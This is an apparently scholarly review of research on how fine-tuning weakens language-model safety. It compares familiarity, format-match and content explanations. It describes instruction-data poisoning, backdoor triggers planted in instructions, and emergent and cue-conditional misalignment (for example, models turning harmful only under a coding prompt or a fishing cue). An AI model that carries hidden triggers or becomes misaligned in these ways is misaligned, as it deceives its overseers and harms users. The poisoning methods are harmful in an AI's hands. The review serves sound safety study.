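The worry that fast learning also helps attackers dates back at least to 2023. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* calls the small amount of data that instruction training needs "a double-edged sword", because a few corrupted examples could change a model as easily as a few good ones. The researchers tested this by poisoning instruction data, or adding examples chosen to plant an unwanted behaviour. They trained Meta's OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, on data in which 1% to 10% of the examples promoted a brand or refused ordinary requests. Small amounts of poisoned data changed the models' behaviour, and larger models were sometimes more vulnerable.

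These experiments did not test whether the models would comply with harmful requests. They varied model size and the amount of poisoned data, but did not compare models that differed in their familiarity with instruction formats.

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) came closer to stating the hypothesis. They suggested that instruction-trained models, which readily follow instructions, might follow malicious ones too. Their main experiments planted backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's output, in Flan-T5 as it learned to classify short texts. The best method that put the trigger in the instruction produced the attacker's chosen label in 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% for the best method that put it in the text to be classified. Xu and colleagues conjectured that instruction-trained models pay more attention to the instruction.

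That compares two places for a trigger in the same model, so it cannot show whether a model unfamiliar with the format would have been safer. Xu and colleagues tried to keep prior familiarity out of the results by taking their instructions from outside Flan's own collection, so that the model would have to learn new ones. Most of their tests counted wrong labels, and only a small trial looked at toxic text.

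Work on emergent misalignment gives better, though indirect, support for the claim that a model which learns harmful data sooner also becomes misaligned sooner. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one instruction-trained model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other questions. They found no meaningful example.

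However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and that stopping training early could keep the skill without the misalignment. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs. A model that learns insecure code quickly may therefore become broadly harmful late or never, so experimenters need to plot task learning and broad harmfulness separately. The distinction matters less when the training data consist of direct answers to harmful requests, because learning the task then means becoming harmful.

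### An example with three models

Refusal training makes it hard to test the hypothesis by comparing released models. The figures below are invented. The attacker wants each model to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.90.

| | Unfamiliar, no refusal training | Familiar, no refusal training | Familiar, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering at all | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
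| Probability of complying, if it answers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Overall probability of complying | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Log-odds of complying | −1.10 | 1.39 | −2.44 |
| Shift in log-odds needed to reach 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.81 | 4.64 |

The first two models are equally likely to comply once they answer, and differ only in how often they answer. That difference alone lowers the required shift by 2.49, which suggests that familiarity makes a model more vulnerable. Refusal training then raises the required shift by 3.83. Someone who compared only an old base model with a modern instruction-trained one would see required shifts of 3.30 and 4.64, and might conclude instead that familiarity protects a model.

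The required shift is also a poor guide to training time, because a model gets a stronger push when it is further from the target. Suppose training changes only these log-odds, z, at a rate proportional to 1 − p. The time needed to go from z₀ to z₁ is then:

time = (z₁ − z₀) + (e^z₁ − e^z₀)

This gives times of 12.0 units for the unfamiliar model, 5.8 for the familiar model without refusal training and 13.6 for the familiar model with it. With refusal training, the familiar model needs almost six times the shift but only a little over twice the time. In real fine-tuning many weights change at once, so the ratio could be quite different.

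A fair test of familiarity in models that refuse would need a fourth model that has refusal training but is unfamiliar with the format. With the same figures, it would comply 2.5% of the time and need a shift of 5.86. Such a model is hard to make because refusal training also teaches the format.

### Knowing how assistants usually behave

Some people in online discussions of emergent misalignment have suggested another way for familiarity to increase harm. Recent base models were trained on many chatbot conversations. In informal trials with hand-picked outputs, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base gave ordinary assistant-style answers to some of the questions researchers use to test for emergent misalignment. A model that so strongly predicts ordinary assistant behavior would assign harmful answers a very low probability. Fine-tuning on harmful answers could then make it act as a different character, such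 as the "evil chatbot" from jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusals), because that character fits the training data better.

The argument resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds between explanations. After n harmful examples:

log-odds of another character = starting log-odds + n × log [p(example | other character) / p(example | ordinary assistant)]

Suppose, again with invented figures, that another character would give such an answer half the time and starts at odds of 1 to 10,000. If a model assigns a 10% probability to such an answer from an ordinary assistant, the other character becomes more likely after six examples. At 0.1%, it takes two. This calculation assumes Bayesian updating, which gradient descent is not, and a model with more experience of assistants might also start with longer odds against any other character.

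This argument is about knowledge of assistants, which is different from familiarity with a layout. A model could learn the question-and-answer layout from school worksheets without knowing anything about chatbots. But unlike splitting the loss, the argument gives a reason why familiarity might make a model more harmful in the end, as well as making it harmful sooner.

The evidence is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that bad advice also caused broad misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which suggests that the effect involves more than losing the habit of refusing. But in the same experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. If surprise were the main cause, obviously wrong advice should have caused more, unless the model treats blatant errors as jokes or incompetence. Zhang and colleagues found an average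 correlation of about 0.3 between models' scores on individual questions before instruction training and after harmful fine-tuning. Something from pretraining seems to carry over, but the correlation is too weak to show what it is.

One opposing account is that assistant behaviour is a thin layer added late in training, which harmful fine-tuning strips off. If so, a model with more exposure to assistants in pretraining should be harder to corrupt.

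### What each explanation predicts

The three main explanations differ most clearly on the following comparisons. Each entry assumes the same harmful data and models with similar abilities and refusal training.

| Comparison | Familiarity | Format match | Content and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in a well-known or a little-known layout, and test in the same layout | Harm rises faster in the well-known layout | No difference, because both match | Little difference |
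| Train in one well-known layout and test in another | Most of the harm carries over | Harm falls | Most of the harm carries over |
| Teach an unfamiliar model the layout with harmless data first | The gap with a familiar model closes | No effect if the match stays the same | No effect beyond that of the extra training |
| Teach a harmless new behaviour, such as answering in rhyme | The familiar model learns this faster too | Depends on the match at test time | Depends on the examples and settings |
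| Train until harm levels off | The gap closes (weak form) or remains (strong form) | Any gap depends on the match | Models end at similar levels |

The argument about characters also leads to a prediction about narrow harmful data. Suppose two models reach the same loss on insecure code, but one was pretrained on far more chatbot conversations. If surprise drives the change of character, the model with more chatbot data should behave worse on unrelated questions, and the difference should shrink when the same code appears in a plain file with no assistant. If familiarity only speeds up learning, the two models should behave alike once their losses are equal.

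## The case that format match matters more than familiarity

The format-match explanation applies a general pattern to harmful behaviour: fine-tuning usually changes a model most on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data.

A standard approximation shows why. Suppose one training step with learning rate η raises the probability of response a to request x. For some other response a′ to a test request x′, the log-probability then changes by about:

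change in log p(a′ | x′) ≈ η ∇log p(a′ | x′) · ∇log p(a | x)

The change is large when the two gradients point the same way, which happens when the model processes both requests with many of the same weights. Two requests in one template share many tokens, so they probably share some of those weights too. The formula has no term for how much of a format the model saw in pretraining. But the gradients depend on the weights that pretraining produced, so pretraining can still affect which inputs the model treats as similar.

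### Matching templates after harmless fine-tuning

Safety researchers came to the idea through experiments with harmless data. Qi and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, but earlier experiments of this kind had used the same template for fine-tuning and testing. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked whether using a different template at test time would keep the model safer.

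They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, once in each of five templates, and tested every resulting model in all five. For the safety test they wrote 400 direct harmful requests in categories where fine-tuned models often fail. As in the study by Qi and colleagues, the attack success rate here counts only responses to which GPT-4 gave the worst grade. These are the rates, in percent, for the three templates that used Llama's chat markers, averaged over three runs:

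| Template in fine-tuning | Tested in plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain chat | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

The Alpaca wording is a short preamble from the Alpaca instruction collection, and the safety prompt is Meta's recommended system message telling the model to be helpful but safe. Some templates are riskier at test time regardless of how the model was trained, so the fair comparison is within each column, where the model fine-tuned with the test template has the highest rate.

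The size of the effect can be estimated for any two templates A and B. Let H(A, B) be the attack success rate after fine-tuning in A and testing in B:

match effect = ½ [H(A, A) + H(B, B)] − ½ [H(A, B) + H(B, A)]

Any fixed risk that a template adds in training or testing cancels out of the match effect. The effect is 10.6 percentage points for plain chat and the safety prompt, 14.4 for plain chat and the Alpaca wording, and 22.3 for the Alpaca wording and the safety prompt.

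The bottom row matters in practice because a developer who fine-tunes with the safety prompt and keeps it for users ends up with a less safe model (18.08%) than one who never uses a safety prompt (11.00%). Lyu and colleagues therefore proposed "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which developers fine-tune without a safety prompt and add it only at deployment. This cut the rate from 18.08% to 1.08%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 33.51% to 30.00%.

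Some of that gain comes from the safety prompt itself, which makes even the original model safer. But the opposite mismatch also helped. Among models tested in plain chat, the one fine-tuned with the safety prompt had a rate of 6.83%, compared with 11.00% for the one fine-tuned in plain chat. Models also became noticeably less safe when they were fine-tuned with one safety prompt and tested with a differently worded one, so a partial match was enough to do damage.

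The style of the request also mattered. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests that read like school mathematics problems. The original model gave the worst kind of answer to at most 4% of them. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with the same template in both stages, the rate rose to between 22% and 41%. Adding 2,483 examples of safe responses to harmful requests to the training data almost eliminated failures on direct requests, but the rate on the mathematical ones was still between 12% and 14%.

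Other models and datasets gave less regular results. In a single run with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the match effect was positive for all three pairs of templates, but only about 5 points for two of them. When tested in plain chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo was actually worse after fine-tuning with the safety prompt (36.25%) than after fine-tuning in plain chat (22.75%). Llama-2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a general instruction collection, had a rate of 42% to 46% when tested with the Alpaca wording, whichever of the three templates it was trained with.

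Each grid came from a single starting model, so these experiments varied format match but not familiarity. They therefore cannot show that familiarity has no effect. Llama-2-7b-chat must have been most familiar with its own chat markers, but its refusal training also used them. A distillation study of chat templates addresses this overlap between familiarity and refusal training more directly.

### Distance from the fine-tuning data

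For harmful training data, the most detailed evidence for the match account comes from research on emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation and that an experimenter can predict before training which questions will draw harmful answers.

The researchers used six instruction-trained models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They tested 12 of the 24 possible pairs of model and dataset. The test prompts were 822 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. To select them, the researchers took a random sample of 2,000 requests and kept those that a model could answer harmfully when told to be evil.

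Before the harmful fine-tuning, they ran each model on the test prompts and the training prompts and recorded its activations at the last token of each. They averaged the training activations to get a central point c, and measured how far a test prompt with activations v was from it:

distance = 1 − (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

GPT-5.4 scored the answers given after fine-tuning for evilness, from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by their distance from the training data, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average score. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern was not already there.

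The −0.73 correlation is for groups of prompts. Averaging 20 scores removes much of the noise, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Li and colleagues report the result for each model's best layer, though a similar pattern held across many layers.

A prompt's distance from the training data may also partly measure how much freedom the prompt allows. A request for advice can get a harmful answer more easily than a request to translate a sentence. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data for the three advice datasets, but insecure code showed no strong link. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that prompts rated by a judge model as leaving more room for a coherent harmful answer drew more such answers after harmful fine-tuning.

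Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for the mechanism. They measured how much of a test prompt's activation lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations, and how similarly fine-tuning shifted the activations of both. At the last token in a middle layer, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3% for random directions. In the final layer, it explained only 26%. This shows that fine-tuning shifts the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, but the study did not measure harm.

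Li and colleagues also tested the idea that harmful fine-tuning makes the model act as a different character. They got four models to misbehave without any training, either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight evil answers. In the fine-tuned versions of these models, harm fell with distance (an average correlation of −0.75). The average correlation was −0.08 with the evil instruction and 0.43 with the eight examples. A general change of character should affect distant prompts about as much as nearby ones, so the decline after fine-tuning counts against the simplest version of that idea. But the results varied widely between models. Olmo 3.1 with the evil instruction had a correlation of −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning.

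### The same content in another format

Distance reflects both subject and format, so Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets to separate the two. They turned bad medical advice into code, making the user's question a request to complete a function and the bad advice the function's contents. They also turned into code a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. They rewrote insecure code as a conversation in which a programmer asks for advice. On average, the rewriting reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5%.

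The format also changed what happened inside the models. The researchers fine-tuned models on different datasets and computed, for each model, the direction in activation space that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.80 when both datasets were conversations (1 would mean identical directions). The similarity fell to 0.46 between medical advice written as conversation and medical advice written as code.

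The experiment does not establish that format match halves or doubles the harm. The test questions were open-ended chat questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. These are closer to conversational training data than to code, so the test format matched the training format only for models trained on conversation. No model took a test with the same questions in code form. The drop in measured harm could therefore mean that a chat test fails to detect some of the harm from training on code, or that training on code teaches less harm in any format.

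Insecure code is hard to reconcile with the match account. Rewriting it as advice brought it closer to the test questions, so misalignment should have risen. Li and colleagues write that advice formats cause more misalignment than code completion, but they also report that misalignment fell for every dataset they rewrote. These claims conflict for insecure code, though not for the medical and aesthetic data. If misalignment did fall for insecure code, something other than match was responsible.

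The rewriting may well have changed more than the format. Bad health advice to a worried person has an obvious victim, while a function containing the same rule could be a programming error. In one example of the rewritten insecure code, the assistant supplies a flawed line and also tells the user that fixing it would be a waste of effort, which the original code never did. A better test would match the versions on length and on judges' ratings of how harmful they seem.

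The result also fits the familiarity hypothesis. Pretraining data contains a lot of medical advice written as conversation and very little written as Python functions. A model might learn less from the code version because that combination is unfamiliar.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the test questions. This left the meaning intact, but the average gap between the best and worst versions of a question was 51 to 74 points on the evilness scale across four models. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in the three models where they tested it. A direction fitted to the earlier evilness scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Putting a question in a new template also changes the surrounding tokens but not the meaning, so the headline correlation of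 −0.73 with distance, which came from prompts with different meanings, may be weak evidence about the effect of templates.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Fine-tuning one model and testing it with two kinds of prompt avoids some of these problems, because the training data and the model's familiarity with every format stay the same. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example from research on emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

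Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that all their models were more misaligned with the coding format. Base models showed the misalignment only in that format, because they answered ordinary questions with code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that common remedies can leave a model looking safe until a prompt resembles the harmful data. They mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. These are the misalignment rates:

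| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Later training on harmless data worked better, but it did not eliminate misalignment. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the misalignment rate fell to almost zero with plain questions and was 0.41% with the coding prompt.

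The cue for misaligned answers can be a subject instead of a layout. In another experiment, every training example was a recipe, and a fifth of them were fish recipes containing poison. The GPT-4o model trained on them gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, some drew misaligned answers. For a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The layout was constant throughout, so a model can tie harm to any feature that separates the bad examples from the good ones.

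Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but with the training instruction restored, they did so almost every time. Similar wording also brought the behaviour back when the meaning was reversed. Under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the models called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate, though results varied a lot between training runs.

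These experiments show that format match can determine whether harm appears, but it probably matters less in ordinary harmful fine-tuning than they suggest. In a mixture, the harmless conversations train the model to answer plain questions well, which encourages it to associate the harmful behavior with code. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, much of the harmful behavior carried over to plain questions.

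The researchers also trained two open models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an instruction that explained the behaviour. The less predictable the training answers were to the model, the more misalignment it later showed when a cue was present. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiar text always caused more harm. However, the experiment varied the familiarity of the answers while keeping the same question-and-answer layout.

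### The Qwen system prompt

In 2026, an experimenter accidentally produced a case of conditional misalignment while trying to repair a harmful version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 harmless conversations. As a control, the experimenter also trained the original model on the same conversations, and that model began giving misaligned answers.

The cause turned out to involve the chat template. If the user supplies no system prompt, Qwen's template inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. It had therefore appeared in all 10,000 training examples. The experimenter tested the control model on 26 questions with and without the sentence about Qwen:

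| | With the Qwen sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, third run | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The original model's answers did not depend on the sentence, so the fine-tuning must have created the link. But the effect is small. The rates count only coherent answers, and the sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent. With every answer counted, the difference in the first run shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.7. Nearly all of the difference came from 18 advice questions the experimenter wrote. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the average difference was close to zero. The training data also may not have been entirely harmless, because some conversations included older assistant replies that nobody had rewritten.

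This system prompt very probably appeared often in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's instruction training. The prompt might have worked as a cue because it was in all the fine-tuning examples, or because it was already tied to the model's usual way of answering. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model with an unfamiliar system prompt would help show which explanation is right.

### JSON output

In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on insecure code. When the test prompts required answers in JSON, 0.96% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.42% for ordinary prose.

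The rate more than doubled, but the difference is about five answers in a thousand, so a slightly different judge or set of questions could change it considerably. Format match is a plausible explanation, because JSON looks more like code than prose does. Dickson suggests instead that a strict format leaves a model less room to refuse. If so, JSON should also raise misalignment after training on bad advice.

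Most of Zhang and colleagues' harmful datasets were advice or forum answers, and the standard questions almost always drew worse answers in their plain wording than in any other layout. This favours format match over a general danger from strict formats as the explanation. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which introduced the medical, financial and sports datasets, had made the related objection that this data resembles the test questions, since both are in plain English and have a person asking what to do. The higher misalignment the data causes may partly reflect easier transfer.

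### How familiarity and match could both operate

None of this evidence rules out familiarity, because the two explanations concern different stages. Familiarity may affect how quickly a model learns harmful behaviour in the training format, and match may affect how much of it appears in the test format. As a rough approximation:

harm in the test format ≈ harm learned in the training format × share that carries over

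Suppose, with invented figures, that a familiar model reaches an attack success rate of 80% in its training format and an unfamiliar one reaches 50%. If the experimenter tests the familiar model in a different format and 30% of the harm carries over, its measured rate is 24%. If the experimenter tests the unfamiliar model in its training format, the measured rate stays at 50%. The experimenter could easily conclude that familiarity protects a model, when the familiar model's rate was lower only because its training and test formats differed.

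Familiarity might also increase the share of harmful behavior that carries over to other formats. A model that has seen requests in dozens of layouts may treat them as interchangeable, so that harmful behavior learned in one spreads to the rest, while a model that has seen few might show the behavior only in the exact layout of its training examples.

Askin and colleagues came closest to testing both factors. They fine-tuned models on harmful responses for 12 combinations of a subject (medicine, finance or sport) and a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task with the same subject. This supports the match account if "match" covers the kind of request as well as its layout.

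To fully control a small model's pretraining, they then built an artificial language in which every task had two valid answers, and arbitrarily called one misaligned. In a world with six tasks, the better the model had learned a task beforehand, the further misalignment spread after fine-tuning on that task in one subject. In a larger world, they raised the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. The spread to other subjects rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest.

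In that setting, both similarity to the fine-tuning data and earlier learning mattered. But the researchers varied how well the model knew a task and which answers it had seen, and neither is the same as knowing a layout. The artificial answers were also harmless, and the model had no refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove.

Separating these explanations would require two models with the same abilities and refusals, one familiar with instruction format A and the other with format B. An experimenter would fine-tune one copy of each model on harmful data in format A and another copy on the same data in format B, testing every copy in both formats throughout training. If only the match between training and test formats matters, the two models should give the same results at every step. If familiarity makes harmful fine-tuning faster, each model should become harmful sooner when trained in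 the format it already knows, whichever format is used for testing. If familiarity instead makes harmful behavior carry over more to other formats, the models should be equally harmful in the training format and differ only in the other one.

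## The case that content and training settings matter more than format

Changing the layout of a fine-tuning example doesn't change the advice, tone or length of its response. The third explanation is that most of the harm comes from these properties and from how long and how intensively the developer trains the model.

In plain gradient descent, the simplest kind of training, the total change in the weights after T steps is:

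change in weights = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The developer chooses the learning rate η and the number of steps. The training examples determine the gradients g, and the responses have the most direct influence because the loss counts only their tokens. Layout affects the gradients too, but it accounts for few of the tokens in a long answer.

### A model trained on its own answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked whether benign fine-tuning weakens refusals because of what the data contains or because of the process itself, which includes compressing the weights and adding LoRA matrices. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on Dolly and a sample of Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 question-answer pairs and no safety-related questions. They made five passes over the data and repeated each run with five random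 seeds. They then counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the public test set SORRY-Bench the model fulfilled.

Training on the original answers made the model much more compliant. After four passes over Dolly, it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. The researchers then kept the questions, had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers, and fine-tuned the model on those. Harmfulness was far lower for both sets of questions, though they published the comparison as a graph without exact figures. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one pass than before training, and by the end it was only slightly less safe than at the start.

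A short calculation shows why a model's own answers should do so little. If p₀ is the model before fine-tuning and the answers are random samples from it, the expected loss of the model p during training is:

expected loss = entropy of p₀ + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term is fixed, and the second, which measures how far p has moved from p₀, starts at zero. The model therefore begins at the lowest expected loss, and training moves it back towards p₀ if it drifts. In practice the model can still memorise a finite set of answers over several passes, which may explain the slight decline in safety at the end.

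The control shows that LoRA and compressed weights do little damage on their own. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the responses. But replacing a response changes its facts, tone, length and use of lists all at once. People wrote the Dolly answers and an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, and either set could differ in style from what Llama would write. Fraser and colleagues name "the content and/or format" of the data as the likely main cause, and they list the format of the fine-tuning prompt among the factors they did not test.

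Style alone may be enough to weaken safety. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless requests for lists or poems sharply raised the attack success rate on harmful requests in the same style. Training on lists caused the largest overall increase, including on requests in other styles, and training on a diverse mixture of styles caused the smallest. An experimenter could separate information from style by having Llama reword the Dolly answers in its own manner without changing what they assert. If the reworded answers weakened safety as much as the originals, style would be a poor explanation for the damage.

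The paper also leaves unclear how much refusal training the model had before fine-tuning. It describes Llama-3.2-1B as instruction-tuned but links to the base version.

### Similarity to the earlier safety data

Fine-tuning responses might do more damage when they resemble the data that taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this by building their own safety-trained models, since developers rarely publish their safety data. They trained base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2, in two sizes each, on 52,000 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection mixed with harmful prompts paired with responses from Llama-2-7b-chat. Most of those responses were presumably refusals.

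To choose the safety examples, they ran both the safety data and the later fine-tuning data through a chat model without safety training. They recorded its activations f at the last token of each response. The score of a safety example s was its average cosine similarity to the N examples in the later dataset:

similarity(s) = (1/N) Σ cos(f(s), f(xᵢ))

They then trained separate models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring or randomly chosen safety examples, with either 1,000 or 5,000 in each set. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on the later dataset and measured the share of harmful test requests that drew unsafe answers. These are the results, in percent, for Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples:

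| Later fine-tuning data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| SAMSum, chat summaries (harmless) | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| 100 list-style answers (harmless) | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |

After fine-tuning on each of the three harmless datasets, harmfulness was only 3 to 5 points higher with similar safety data than with less similar data, and after fine-tuning on the harmful answers it was lower. Across all four models and both sizes of safety set, however, the models with the most similar safety data ended up more harmful in 31 of 32 comparisons, by an average of 6 points.

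Much of that gap existed before the later fine-tuning. The models with the most similar safety data started out 4.5 points more harmful on average, although for Llama-2-7B the starting levels were nearly equal. The effect of similarity is therefore small when measured as change from the starting level. Some of it may also be noise. In one Alpaca comparison, the random safety set did 8 points worse than the most similar one, which the theory does not predict.

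The amount of safety data mattered more. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 55.67% of the test requests if it had no prior safety training, and to 29.67% if it had first trained on the full set of about 7,700 safety examples. Adding more safety examples to SAMSum, so that they made up 3% of the data, cut the second figure to 2.67%. This is good evidence that a small change in content can have a large effect.

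The similarity measure probably captures format as well as content. In a preliminary experiment, Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca examples into 20 clusters by their representations in Llama-2-7b-chat, and described each cluster as "representing a different question format". One cluster contained requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy, and fine-tuning on 100 examples from it seriously weakened the model's refusals. Activations at the end of a response could easily reflect whether it was a numbered list or a paragraph, so a "similar" safety example might resemble the later data in subject, or only in length and layout.

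Hsiung and colleagues also checked whether the model might already have trained on the most damaging examples. A standard test, which looks for unexpectedly improbable words, suggested that it had not. This is evidence against memorisation as the reason why they did damage, but a model can be familiar with the layout of numbered lists without having seen these particular ones.

### Better and worse answers to the same questions

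Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of content in their work on emergent misalignment. They took chemistry questions from a public forum and made two training sets, one with each question's most upvoted answer and the other with its most downvoted. Both sets had the same questions, the same layout and human-written answers. Both caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

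The difference is hard to attribute to layout or to familiarity with it. Downvoted answers may be shorter or ruder as well as less accurate, so "content" here includes length and tone. Content is a less obvious explanation for the damage from the upvoted answers, since readers had judged them to be good. Forum answers may be blunter than a chatbot's, or almost any fine-tuning may erode some of the earlier safety training.

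### Training length and learning rate

A pass over the data is a poor unit for comparing training runs because the number of steps in a pass varies so much. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 examples in batches of 64, or about 229 steps per pass. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or 43 steps per pass. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues made ten passes over ten examples, which could mean as few as ten steps in total.

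Learning rate also matters, as does the choice of examples within a single harmless dataset. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) ranked the examples in Dolly by how much each was expected to weaken refusals, divided the ranking into five subsets, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each. The attack success rate fell steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest at every learning rate tested. But at a learning rate of 0.00001, even the riskiest subset produced an attack success rate of only 13.9%, much lower than at higher learning rates.

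Harmfulness can fall as fine-tuning continues. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-trained models on five harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B, which began with a harmfulness rate of 27%, was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

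Fraser and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later study, found that harmfulness rose or stayed high as training continued. The two studies used different models and settings, but the disagreement may also come partly from how they measured harmfulness. The earlier study counted fulfilled requests, while the later one mainly used Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, they often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes, for example, the model complied with more requests but gave fewer answers that Llama Guard flagged. The choice of test requests could also change the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set.

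Some models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, began answering harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a lone letter gives no harmful information. The best-scoring ARC version of Qwen3-8B had a measured harmfulness rate of 35.76%, up from 6.80% before fine-tuning, and much of that rise could come from such mislabelling. Studies that compare fine-tuning formats need to check that the models still write sensible answers, or they may count incoherent replies as harmful.

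### Early and late misalignment

When models are fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, when misalignment appears depends heavily on the subject being tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. After training, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as violence and obedience, three times each, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Using the difference between the two copies' scores excludes damage that any fine-tuning on code would cause.

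The largest Qwen and DeepSeek models in the study were the only 2 of 12 to become misaligned in both of their runs. Insecure code lowered Qwen3-235B's score by about 1 point and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 3 to 4. Three other models became misaligned in only one run. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40.

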